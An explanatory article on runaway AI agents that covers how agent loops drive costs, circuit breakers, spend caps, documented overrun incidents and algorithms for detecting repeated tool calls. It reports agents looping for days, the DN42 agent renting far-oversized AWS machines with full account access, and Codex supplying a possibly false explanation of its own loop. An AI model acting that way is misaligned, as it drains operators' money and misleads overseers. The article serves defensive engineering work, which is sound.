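# Loop detection, spend caps and circuit breakers for runaway AI agents

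## How agents run, what they cost, and what a circuit breaker does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. People use agents to repair software, search the web and analyse data, often unattended. Most runs end when the work is done, but in some the agent repeats the same action for hours or keeps trying new ones long after success has become unlikely. The owner pays for every attempt, and a few of these runaway runs have cost thousands of dollars. Engineers guard against them with loop detection, spend caps and circuit breakers. Loop detection looks for repeated actions. Spend caps block further calls once a run or an account has spent a set amount. Circuit breakers stop an activity when some measurement crosses a limit, and allow it again only after a test or a reset. These guards are fairly easy to code, but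 it is much harder to choose limits that stop runaway runs without stopping an agent that has good reason to work for six hours.

### From request to final answer

The harness is the ordinary code around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output (the observation) to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. A step is one model call with its tool calls and their results. A run, which research papers also call a trajectory, is all the steps on one task.

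The documentation for Anthropic's kit for building agents gives an example in which a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to fix the failing tests in a file. In step one, Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. In step two, it reads the source file and the test file. In step three, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In step four, it reports that the tests pass and requests no tool, so the run ends.

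The harness ended that run because the fourth response contained no tool call, not because the tests passed. It would also have stopped if that response had been "I could not fix this", and it would have run the tests a third time if Claude had asked. *Expensively Quadratic*, a post by exe.dev, a company that builds a coding agent, shows the entire loop in about ten lines of Python. In that code, control returns to the user only when a response contains no tool calls.

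The model's output therefore determines when the loop stops. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such an exit does not count as a bound, since nothing forces the model to take it. One of their examples is a program that kept calling a model as long as the model's reply ended in a tool request. Each web search added two messages to the history, and the code limited neither the number of calls nor the time. Because agents loop by design, Hou and colleagues reserve the term "infinite agentic loop" for a cycle that can keep triggering costly or state-growing operations with no effective limit. Anthropic considers it fine to run agents without limits on well-defined tasks, but warns that a request such as "improve this codebase" can run long, and recommends a budget for agents in production.

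Models don't seem to stop reliably by themselves when they can't solve a task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software issues. All eight solved 230 of the issues, and all eight failed on another 100. In general, the models used more tokens (the units of text, about a word or part of one, in which providers measure and bill use) on the issues that none of them solved than on those they all solved. GPT-5 used under half a million more per issue, and Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task, so they keep exploring and re-reading. That seems likely, though hard issues would take more tokens even under a perfect stopping rule, and developers have since released newer models.

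### Why cost outruns the number of steps

Because the harness resends the history at every step, each step costs more than the one before it. Suppose the first call sends *c* tokens and every step adds *g* tokens of model output and observations. Step *t* then sends *c* + (*t* − 1)*g* tokens, and a run of *T* steps sends

*T*·*c* + *g*·*T*(*T* − 1)/2

input tokens. The left-hand term grows in proportion to the number of steps and the right-hand term with its square. With *c* = 10,000 and *g* = 2,000, a run of 100 steps sends 10.9 million tokens and a run of 200 steps sends 41.8 million. At 4 dollars per million, which Anthropic's *Pricing* gives as the input price of Claude Opus 5.5, that comes to about 44 and 167 dollars. Twice the steps cost nearly four times the money.

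Few operators pay that much, because providers discount text they have already processed. The provider caches its work on the start of the prompt, and a later call that begins with exactly the same text reads it from the cache. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 5 dollars per million tokens to write to a cache that lasts five minutes and 20 cents per million to read from it. In the example, the first step writes *c* tokens, and each later step writes *g* new ones and reads everything older. Over the run, this makes *c* + (*T* − 1)*g* tokens written and (*T* − 1)*c* + *g*(*T* − 1)(*T* − 2)/2 tokens read. The number of tokens read still grows with the square of *T*, but each one costs a twentieth of the uncached price.

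| Steps | Input tokens sent | Cost at the full input price | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | $12 | $1.11 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $44 | $3.18 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $167 | $10.32 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $654 | $36.60 |

The table leaves out the cost of the model's output, which grows linearly with the number of steps. If 500 of the 2,000 new tokens in each step were output, at 20 dollars per million, the 100-step run would cost one dollar more.

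Real bills follow the same pattern. An engineer at exe.dev plotted the cost of an ordinary coding conversation, which came to 12.93 dollars. Cache reads made up half the cost by the time the conversation reached 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end. *Watch out for cache read costs* includes an example that starts at 60,000 tokens and adds 5,500 per step. On Claude Opus 5 it costs 2.32 dollars after 20 steps and 21.34 dollars after 100, so five times the steps cost about nine times as much. On GPT-5.6 Sol the same run goes from 2.16 to 36.20 dollars, because OpenAI doubles the input price for the entire call once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that Bai and colleagues broke down by token type, cache reads were the largest item in every phase of the work.

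The discount is also easy to lose. Bolin notes that a cache read needs an exact match from the first token onwards, so changing the list of tools mid-run loses it. At step 200 of the example, the prompt holds 408,000 tokens, and the input for that step costs about 9 cents if the cache is intact but about 2 dollars if the whole prompt has to be written to the cache again. A tool that takes longer than five minutes can have the same effect, because the cache may expire by then.

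Summarising the history makes total cost grow in proportion to the number of steps. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and many harnesses replace the older part of the conversation with a short summary as the prompt nears some threshold. The prompt then grows until the next summary shortens it again. If the harness cuts the prompt to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000, the average call sends about 110,000 tokens, and each step costs a little over 3 cents in input at the cached prices above.

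Summarizing controls the cost of one long useful run, but it also removes the natural end that a full window imposes. Without summaries, the example run would fill a window of one million tokens near step 496, and the harness could send nothing more. With summaries, it can go on indefinitely. At one step every ten seconds and 3 cents a step, that comes to roughly 280 dollars a day.

The summaries lose information as well. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other agents build each summary on the previous one, so each round can only lose more information. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), an experiment on agents that analyse data, summarising halved token use on runs with prompts above 60,000 tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Summarising also makes loops more common, and *DeLoop* (2026) traces the extra loops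 to calls that the harness had summarised.

### The circuit breaker in distributed software

Circuit breakers for agents take their name and idea from web services, which borrowed them from electrical wiring. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in his book *Release It!*, which was new in May 2007 (Toolshed Technologies, 2007) and reached a second edition in 2018 (Nygard, *Release It!, 2nd Edition*). He wanted to stop a simpler kind of loop, in which a program calls a remote service, the call fails, and the program immediately tries again, perhaps many times. In the slides of his talk *Failure Comes in Flavors* (Nygard), he argues that faults cluster. A service that has just failed will probably stay broken for minutes or hours, so an immediate retry will almost certainly fail too. The retries also tie up the caller and add load to the service when it is least able to handle it.

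Nygard's remedy is to wrap the dangerous call in a small component with three states:

- **Closed.** As in a wire, a closed circuit lets the current through. The breaker passes every call to the service and counts failures. A success sets the count back to zero. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker opens.
- **Open.** The breaker refuses every call immediately with an error and never contacts the service. This lasts for a cool-down period.
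- **Half-open.** After the cool-down the breaker lets one call through as a test. If it succeeds, the breaker closes again; if it fails, the breaker reopens and a new cool-down starts.

Martin Fowler's article *Circuit Breaker* (2014) implements the pattern in sample code, where the breaker opens after five timeouts with no success between them. Fowler notes that the breaker can also trip on a failure rate, such as 50%, instead of a count, or use different thresholds for different errors, such as ten for timeouts and three for refused connections. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts only failures within a recent period and describes the cool-down as time for the system to fix whatever caused them.

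### Why it misses a looping agent

Such a breaker can wrap each thing an agent depends on, such as the model provider's service, the file system and the search tool, but it won't stop an agent that keeps repeating successful calls. For example, an agent may open a configuration file, fail to find the setting it wants, and open the same file again. Each time, the file tool returns the contents within milliseconds and the provider returns a well-formed response, so both breakers record a success and reset their failure counts to zero. After 200 rounds, both counts are still zero and the bill is about 10 dollars at the cached prices above. A time limit on each call doesn't help either, because every call is quick. The docs.rs documentation for *tool-loop-guard*, a small open-source library for catching repeated calls, gives these two gaps as the reason the library exists.

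The breaker often misses even loops in which something goes wrong. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly tried to read a file that did not exist. From the harness's side the tool worked, because it reported that the file was missing, and that message went to the model as an ordinary observation. Fowler advises leaving such errors out of the count, since they are part of a program's regular logic. That is sound advice for a web service, but a breaker that follows it would not stop this loop.

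The cool-down also works poorly for agents. A remote service can recover while the breaker waits, because someone repairs it or its load drops. An agent's prompt does not change while the agent is stopped, so after ten minutes the model receives the same history as before. Its output varies somewhat from call to call, so a fresh attempt may escape the loop, but the wait does not make that more likely. Resetting an agent's breaker therefore has to involve some change, such as a new instruction, a different history or a person's decision to continue.

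Nygard's older circuit breaker pattern still works well when an agent keeps calling a service that is refusing requests. It protects the service, but the agent itself needs a breaker with a different input.

### Four things to measure

*Repetition* is the closest substitute for the failure count. The harness reduces each tool call's name and arguments to a short fingerprint and counts how often that fingerprint recurs among recent calls. Exact repeats are common enough to matter. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports tests in which one model made the same call three or more times in a row in 12.4% of its samples, and another did so in 28.9%.

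A limit on *steps or time* needs no interpretation. The harness counts model calls or minutes and halts the run at a fixed number. tianpan.co's *Agent Circuit Breakers*, a practitioner's essay without measurements, likens this limit to a household fuse that blows only after the damage. It adds that a team whose agent hits the limit on a hard task tends to raise it, which makes the next runaway larger. Under the cost formula, raising a cap from 100 steps to 200 increases the worst case in the example from about 3 dollars to 10 with caching, and from 44 to 167 without.

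*Spend* measures the loss directly, in tokens or dollars, and reflects the large differences in price between steps. A breaker can act on the running total or the rate of spending. For an agent that normally costs 10 cents a request, $5 a minute is suspicious well before the total is high enough to cause concern.

Operators care about progress, meaning whether the run has come nearer to its goal, but harnesses have to use a proxy for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes checking whether the agent's state has changed over the last several steps. The tianpan.co essay proposes having the agent report its remaining subgoals at intervals and tripping the breaker if the list stops shrinking. This catches an agent that wanders without repeating itself, but it relies on the model's account of its own work, and the model's judgement about when to stop was already the weak point.

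### False trips and missed trips

A breaker on any of these quantities can halt a run that would have succeeded (a false trip, or "false abort" in papers on early stopping) or fail to halt one that was runaway or doomed (a missed trip).

Even Anthropic's four-step example could trip a circuit breaker falsely, because Claude ran the test command in step one and again in step three, with an edit in between. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* formally defines a loop as the same call appearing twice within a window of recent calls. With a window of four or more, that definition would have halted the run just as the repair worked. The guide's informal definition requires some larger number of repeats and would have let the run continue. The problem is worse on longer tasks. *Same Context, Different Agents* reports loops in 22% of GPT-5.5's runs on tasks of one to three steps, and in 70% on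 tasks of eleven or more. Some of that repetition is waste, but an operator who treated all of it as runaway behaviour would halt most of the long runs.

Spending is also a noisy sign of a runaway agent. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs by the same model on the same issue typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. A cap set at a task's usual cost would therefore stop many runs whose only problem was taking a longer route.

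When good runs vastly outnumber runaways, even a small false-trip rate makes most of a circuit breaker's halts false. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 20 are runaways, and the breaker catches 18 of them but wrongly halts 5% of the rest. Then 49 of its 67 halts are false, and the breaker is worth using only if catching a runaway saves more than about 2.7 times what a wrongly halted run was worth.

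False trips are also hard to count, because an operator who halts a run never learns whether it would have finished. Operators can measure the false-trip rate only on runs that were allowed to continue to the end, either by applying the trip condition to the logs afterwards or by recording when a breaker would have tripped without stopping the agent.

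## Documented cases of runaway agents

Failures to stop a runaway agent are easier to document than false alarms, because the owner gets a bill and may complain about it in public. Software developers often do this in GitHub issues. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns by agents from 21 open-source projects on GitHub, dating from 2023 to 2026. Every entry cites and quotes a public GitHub page, so readers can check far more of the evidence than they can for the better-known stories about runaway agents.

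### Khan's catalogue of budget overruns

Khan started with GitHub projects that have a tag such as *ai-agent*, use Python, TypeScript or Rust, and have at least 1,000 stars. Khan kept only those that offered a budget, cost or token limit, or had an issue whose title mentioned a cost overrun or runaway spending. Khan then searched the issues for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and included an issue if it reported a loss in dollars or a jump in tokens, if it described a specific way the failure happened, or if a maintainer acknowledged the wider problem.

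Most of the entries came from two batches. The first began with about 950 search results. A language model filtered them for relevance to cost, a person read what remained, and about 8% were kept. For the second batch, a person did the searching, and about 83% were kept. Khan reports the same range of mechanisms and a similar mix of projects in the second batch alone, so the language model's filter probably didn't distort the results much. However, both batches relied on words that people use when something has gone wrong.

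The search produced 110 entries. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents, in which a user reported a cost overrun with reproducible symptoms. In another 28, a maintainer admitted that a limit was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, sorted the entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, remarks by maintainers and feature requests. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings (89.4%), compared with about 35% expected by chance with the same mix of labels. Three of the 113 ratings belong to entries that Khan later renumbered. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.837, a high value on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

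However, the raters didn't score the split that yields the figure of 63 confirmed incidents. Khan made that split separately, calls it an editorial grouping, and notes that filtering the catalogue by its labels won't reproduce it. Of the 110 entries, 82 carry a bug label, so Khan must have left 19 of those out of the confirmed incidents. The kappa of 0.837 is good evidence that the entries are what their labels claim, but little evidence for the exact figure of 63. Khan also warns that the raters had most trouble telling feature requests from unfixed bugs, since an issue titled "Can we control X?" could be either.

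Khan grouped all 110 entries, including the feature requests, by the mechanism that drove up the cost.

| Mechanism group | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growth of the prompt | 13 | 7 |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
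| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

The raters agreed much less on these groups, with a kappa of 0.44. They agreed reliably on only two, poor visibility of costs (0.78) and images and other media (0.65). This is probably partly because one incident can fit several groups. An agent that retries a failing call while its prompt grows fits two, and Khan found growing prompts as a side effect in incidents filed under retry loops and delegation. With agreement this low, a different pair of raters might well reverse the order of the two largest groups.

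Even so, the table suggests that a detector for repeated calls would address only part of the problem. In the delegation group, an agent starts several sub-agents at once, and each checks the shared budget before the others have recorded their spending. Every check passes, and the total exceeds the cap even though no sub-agent has repeated a call. Khan also wrote and tested a budget library that prevents this race condition.

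### Recurrence without a rate

Khan claims that overruns recur across independent projects but makes no claim about how often they happen. The sample couldn't support one, because Khan chose projects partly for showing signs of overruns. The sample also leaves out closed products such as Cursor and Replit's agent, incidents recorded on companies' private trackers, and anything not in English. LangChain's family of projects accounts for 33 of the 110 entries, perhaps because its software overruns more often or just because more people use it.

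The counts by year have the same weakness. They are 18 for 2023, 25 for 2024, 52 for 2025 and 15 for the first four months of 2026. Many more people were running agents in 2025 than in 2023, so the increase doesn't show that individual runs became riskier. Calculating a rate per run would require the total number of runs, which issue trackers don't record.

Khan tested whether the selection of projects had created the pattern by taking 20 highly starred projects under the search term "LLM agent", without first filtering for signs of overruns. Khan collected 3,461 of their issues, read 186 in full and found 63 likely overruns (coincidentally the same number as in the main catalogue) in 12 of the 20 projects. This is decent evidence that overruns aren't confined to the projects Khan had picked. But only one person coded these issues, and only about 25 of the 63 had evidence from the whole discussion.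 The 12 out of 20 figure is the share of projects with at least one complaint, so it doesn't show what share of runs overran.

One user reported the largest loss in the catalogue, about 2,150 dollars, which accounts for much of the total. In two other entries, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got stuck summarising its own history. One user spent 235 dollars in four days this way. The discussion of the other entry refers to at least ten similar issues filed between August and December 2025.

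A step limit would not have caught some entries. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a second model observes the agent's run and condenses it, and a single call by that observer could use up to two million tokens. In another Mastra entry, the framework had a token limiter, but it didn't run on each pass through the loop. A maintainer of smolagents, a small agent library, explained that the team had decided against shortening the text that accumulates from step to step because doing so would introduce silent errors. That is a reasonable choice for an agent doing useful work, but it also lets a runaway agent's prompt keep growing.

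Khan found no entry in which anything prevented an overrun before a user had paid. Users have no reason to file an issue when a guard works, so a catalogue of complaints can't count prevented overruns, and their absence doesn't prove that existing guards don't work.

### The accounting agent

The fastest loss reported in a reputable source came from an agent that reconciled accounts. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security-consulting arm based on its own fieldwork, describes the case. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests from one program to another) in less than an hour. The incident, which involved no attacker, cost about 50,000 dollars and disrupted business transactions in progress.

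*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that a financial-services company had given an agent read and write access to its billing databases so that it could resolve anomalies in the ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then kept trying to force a correction, and every attempt made more paid calls. Churchill, who runs Workloft Labs, which operates its own fleet of agents, took the facts from Mandiant's report and Help Net Security's article.

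The published figures imply an average of about $3.30 per call and more than four calls per second, both of which are odd for one agent calling one model. At an uncached price of $4 per million input tokens, $3.30 buys over 800,000 tokens, and an agent that takes ten seconds per step makes only 360 calls an hour. So either the agent ran many calls in parallel, or most of the expensive calls went to some other paid service. In the second case, a cap on model tokens would not have limited most of the spending.

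Churchill argues that the company needed a ceiling that the harness checks before each call, and gives the example of a rate cap that stops the agent at call 200. At the average price per call, the agent would have spent about 670 dollars by then and run for less than a minute. A limit on spending per minute would have stopped it about as quickly, because the agent averaged more than 800 dollars a minute. The figure of 200 is only an illustration. Nobody has published how many calls this agent makes in a normal hour, and an agent working normally through a month's ledger might also make 200 calls in quick succession.

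Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill names the company or reports what ended the loop. The broad outline is credible because Mandiant's consultants investigate incidents for clients and would normally see logs. However, outsiders can't check the call count or the bill, and Churchill's article adds detail but no independent confirmation.

### The Semafor editor's Codex loop

Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes his own, much smaller loss in *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026). He had been using the desktop version of Codex for months at little cost when a software fault erased all his chats. After he reinstalled the program and asked Codex to revive an ambitious project, the agent began reviewing the same data over and over. It ran on a Mac Mini that he reached remotely, and he didn't check on it during two weeks in Europe because his connection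 was poor.

He found out on a Sunday morning after the trip, when he saw that OpenAI had been charging him 5 dollars at a time, on some days more than 20 times. He had never limited how often his account could buy more credit. The total was just under 500 dollars, or about 100 charges, which at 20 a day would be five days of looping, though he doesn't give the loop's dates. OpenAI did not refund him.

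This is good evidence of the cost, because Albergotti saw the charges and published under his own name. The evidence for the cause is weaker. Codex, which had written the prompt, also gave the explanation that the agent had taken it "too literally". A model asked afterwards why a run went wrong can produce a plausible but false reason, and Albergotti doesn't describe checking the answer against a log. He also doesn't say which calls the agent repeated. A simple count of repeats would have caught an identical command within minutes, but the count might have stayed low for days if the agent read the data in slightly different portions each time.

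### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a volunteer network where hobbyists practise running internet routing technology. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives the community's version of what happened there in May 2026. On 9 May, an account called JertLinc3522 opened an issue on DN42's code site. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent and asked the administrators to register it so that it could build an index of the network. It said its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its key for the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide and closed the issue.

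The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agent chose five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 gigabit-per-second connection, along with load balancers and other services. The aim was to scan the DN42 network at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of failure. Any one of the five machines had enough bandwidth for that, and most DN42 members take part through small rented servers that need far less. The agent then applied its template, a file from which AWS builds a whole set of machines, several times, which duplicated the set.

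The operator shut the agent down after about a day, when the charges reached their card. The bill was $6,531.30, and InfoQ reports that AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a vendor of agent controls, notes that the whole story rests on Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's claims. The original issue and the operator's email to the DN42 mailing list are either behind a sign-in or missing from the public archive. In that email the operator reported the bill and asked for donations, which gave them a reason to stress its size. Lan Tian also quotes a participant in DN42's chat who thought the first request didn't sound like an agent and suspected a scam. Other members toyed with the agent, and Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting its AWS traffic and setting traps for it, so they may have caused some of the cost.

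If the story is broadly true, this agent overspent without looping in the usual sense. Nearly all the damage came from a few decisions to rent machines, which AWS bills by the hour whether or not the agent does anything further. The run would have looked cheap against a token budget, and stopping the agent would not have stopped the charges unless someone also deleted the machines. Only the template deployment was repeated, and a check for duplicate deployments could have kept the bill down. That check would not have flagged the first set of five machines, which were already far too big for the job.

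### Four agents, eleven days and 47,000 dollars

Writers on agent costs often repeat the story of four LangChain agents, built to research market data, that talked to each other for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Its many versions seem to come from a single account, so the story may be less well attested than it looks.

Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a Medium post that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published it. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to a company called GetOnStack. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* reposts a first-person version in which the team describes deploying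 the agents and watching the bill climb. These accounts are consistent with a single story told by the people who ran the system. ZenML adds that GetOnStack spent six weeks building safeguards and is now developing a platform for deploying such agents, so the company stood to gain from readers' alarm, though that doesn't make the story false.

Details changed as others retold it:

- Kelly dates the loop to November 2025, the month in which, according to Anhaia, Tech Startups covered it. TinyFish dates the bill to January 2025 and has it hanging in a frame on the desk of a Dr. Artemis "Artie" Deadlock, who is almost certainly a fictional character.
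- Anhaia and freeCodeCamp have the team learning of the loop from an invoice, while RapidFlow Automation and Kelly have them learning of it from a dashboard.
- Kelly gives the duration as 264 hours, which is exactly eleven times 24 and looks like a multiplication rather than a reading from a log.

The reported costs are also hard to reconcile. In the version that Data Party THU reposted, the system cost $127 in its first week, $18,400 in its fourth and $47,000 in total, which leaves about $28,500 for weeks two and three. If the loop filled the last eleven days at week four's daily rate, it would account for roughly $29,000. The other $18,000 would then have been spent while the agents weren't looping, though they had recently cost $127 a week. The total is still possible if the loop started earlier and cost more per day at the beginning than at the end. But an agent's calls usually get more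 expensive as its history grows, so one would expect the opposite.

The only source for the eleven-day loop and its $47,000 bill is the team that described them, and later retellings don't make the figures more certain. Similar caution applies to a Claude Code loop that freeCodeCamp mentions alongside this case, which supposedly cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. Such a wide range suggests that somebody estimated the cost without seeing a bill.

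### Signals before the bill

In each of these cases, something measurable had become unusual well before the owner saw the full cost. The table lists the most likely signal for each case, inferred from the published descriptions. These signals look more reliable in hindsight than they would be in practice, because the table includes only runs that went wrong. Many healthy agents also make four calls a second or cost far more this month than last, but nobody reports those runs.

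A repeat counter might have caught the Codex and Claude Code loops, but there were few repeats to count in the DN42 case, where the expensive decision was visible in a template before any machine started. Hourly spending would have stood out in every case in the table, provided that the harness counted cloud charges as well as tokens and the operator knew what a normal hour cost.

| Case | Reported cost | Signal visible before the bill | Strength of the evidence |
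|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | More than four paid calls a second, following a failed formatting tool | Mandiant's case study of an unnamed company, via Help Net Security |
| Semafor editor's Codex loop | Just under $500 | More than 20 charges of $5 on some days | The owner's own published story; Codex supplied the cause |
| DN42 scan (overspending without a loop) | $6,531, reportedly cut to $1,894 | Five 48-processor machines in the template, then duplicates of the whole set | One participant's write-up and the operator's claims |
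| Four LangChain agents | $47,000 | Weekly cost up from $127 to $18,400 | The team's own telling, which others repeated |
| Claude Code summarising loop | $235 | The same history summarised repeatedly, at about $59 a day | A public GitHub issue in Khan's catalogue |

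## Detecting repeated actions

An agent that keeps making the same tool call is the easiest runaway to catch, because the harness already holds every call as text and only has to compare them. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro* on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the model sporadically called a tool for hours, in some cases for 37 hours, though every call succeeded. When the user ran the same prompt again a few minutes later, it finished within seconds. If the arguments stayed the same, a limit on identical calls would have ended this loop early. Deciding which calls to treat as identical is harder, because agents that are working properly also repeat calls.

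### The basic algorithm

After each step, the harness does the following:

1. It puts the tool's name and arguments into a standard form. Arguments usually arrive as JSON, a text format made of named fields, in which the order of the fields doesn't matter. The *tool-loop-guard* library, documented on docs.rs, sorts the field names and removes spare spaces, so that two calls with the same content always produce the same text.
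2. It hashes that text, which means computing a short fixed-length code from it. Two equal texts always have equal hashes, and two different texts almost never do. Some harnesses add the observation to the text before hashing.
3. It stores the hash in a sliding window that holds the last *w* steps and drops the oldest entry when a new one arrives.
4. It counts how often the new hash occurs in the window, and trips if the count has reached *k*.

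In pseudocode, with two optional additions to the comparison:

```
window = []

after each step (tool, args, observation):
    parts = [tool, standard_form(args)]
    if compare_observation:
        parts.append(clean(observation))
    if compare_files:
        parts.append(hash_of_working_files_before_the_call)
    h = sha256(join(parts, separator))
    window.append(h)
    window = last w entries of window
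    if window.count(h) >= k:
        trip()
```

The separator prevents two different calls from producing the same text. The `clean` function removes details such as timestamps, and the example below shows why.

A threshold of *k* means different things in different implementations. *tool-loop-guard* is described as tripping when a call occurs "more than threshold times", but in its example a threshold of 3 trips on the third call. *loop_detection.go*, a source file from the terminal coding agent Crush, sets the maximum at 5 and trips on the sixth. The numbers below give the count at which a detector acts.

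### A ten-step example

Suppose an agent is repairing a program that reads dates, and its harness uses a window of eight steps and a threshold of three, as in the *tool-loop-guard* example. A, B and C are successive states of the agent's working files. The last three columns show each comparison's count at each step.

| Step | Call | Observation | Files before the call | Call alone | Call and observation | Call and files |
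|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run tests | 2 failed | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | read parser.py | original text | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | edit parser.py, first fix | saved | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | run tests | 1 failed | B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | edit parser.py, second fix | saved | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | run tests | 1 failed | C | 3, trips | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | read parser.py | changed text | C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | search for "timeout" | no matches | C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
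| 9 | search for "timeout" | no matches | C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | search for "timeout" | no matches | C | 3, trips | 3, trips | 3, trips |

A harness that compares only the calls halts the agent at step 6, while its repair is going well. The agent reran the tests because it had changed the program, as Claude did in Anthropic's example, and it also had good reason to reread the file at step 7. If the hash also includes either the observation or the files, the harness doesn't halt the agent until step 10, when the agent has run the same useless search three times.

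The two additions give different results when an edit doesn't change the test output. If all three test runs had reported "2 failed", the observation would have been the same each time, and the harness would have halted the agent at step 6. Comparing the files would have let it continue, because the agent had tried a different fix before each run. Whether it should continue is debatable, since three failed fixes are normal in a hard repair but thirty probably aren't. AtomCode, a coding agent, is lenient and blocks a repeated call only if the earlier calls gave the same output and nothing changed the agent's state in between.

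A harness that compares files should hash their contents instead of counting edits. If an agent adds a line, removes it and adds it again, the hash returns to an earlier value, which reveals the cycle. The harness must also ignore files that change as a side effect, such as the logs and caches that many test runners write into the working folder. Otherwise, every test run seems to happen in a new state. Comparing files doesn't help when the agent works elsewhere, such as in a browser or a remote database.

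### How a timestamp hides a loop

Suppose the search tool also reports how long it took. Steps 8, 9 and 10 now return "no matches (12 ms)", "no matches (9 ms)" and "no matches (11 ms)". Each text has a different hash, so the count for call and observation stays at 1 however long the agent continues.

An earlier version of *Tool-loop detection* in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, dealt with this by hashing only part of each shell command's result. It hashed the status, the exit code, the output and whether the command had timed out, but left out the duration, process number, session number and working directory. This removed noise added by the harness but not noise printed by the command. If a test runner ends with a line like "finished in 0.41 s", the hash would still change whenever the time did.

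Cleaning the output more aggressively can make progress look like repetition. A harness that deleted every number would turn "2 failed" and "1 failed" into the same text and halt the example at step 6. The safe approach is to remove only fields known to be noise, which requires someone to write rules for each tool.

Irrelevant differences in the arguments have the same effect. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many providers' models, warns in its kit's documentation, *Doom-Loop Detection*, that calls never match if the model generates a new timestamp or random value each time. To avoid this, a tool's developer can use a setting called `loopKey` to specify which fields matter. For a web search, the key could ignore capitalization and surrounding spaces. The *tool-loop-guard* library similarly accepts a custom key that ignores a field such as a request number.

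According to its documentation, the open-source coding agent OpenHands compares actions by tool name, content and "thought", the text the model writes alongside the call. If a model ran the same command ten times but worded its explanation differently each time, those would therefore count as ten different actions. Models easily reword their explanations, so this method probably misses some real loops, although OpenHands doesn't publish how many.

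Comparing only the call lets the harness refuse a repeat before running it. Stricter comparisons also need the observation, which exists only after the call has run and, for example, a duplicate email has been sent. AtomCode avoids this problem by using the results of earlier calls. If enough identical calls all gave the same output, it blocks the next one before it runs.

### Alternating calls and longer cycles

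Some agents alternate between two calls, such as opening one file, then another, then the first again. A detector that counts only calls in a row never gets past 1, because each call resets the count for the other. A sliding window can catch the pattern if it's long enough for its threshold. When a call recurs every *p* steps, *k* occurrences span (*k* − 1)*p* + 1 steps, so the window catches the cycle only if

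*p* ≤ (*w* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

With *w* = 8 and *k* = 3, the limit on cycle length is 3.5, so the harness in the example would catch cycles of up to three steps. Crush requires six identical steps in the last ten, which gives a limit of 1.8. An agent that alternates between two calls puts only five of each in that window, so it can continue indefinitely without triggering the detector.

Several projects add a separate check for agents that alternate between two steps. OpenHands detects a loop after six cycles between two action-observation pairs. Calute, an agent library, warns at four and treats six as critical. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, looks for the same pattern, as does the *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* in AutoControl, a library for operating desktop programs. These checks miss a cycle of three different calls, though a more general check over a window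 of recent calls may still catch it.

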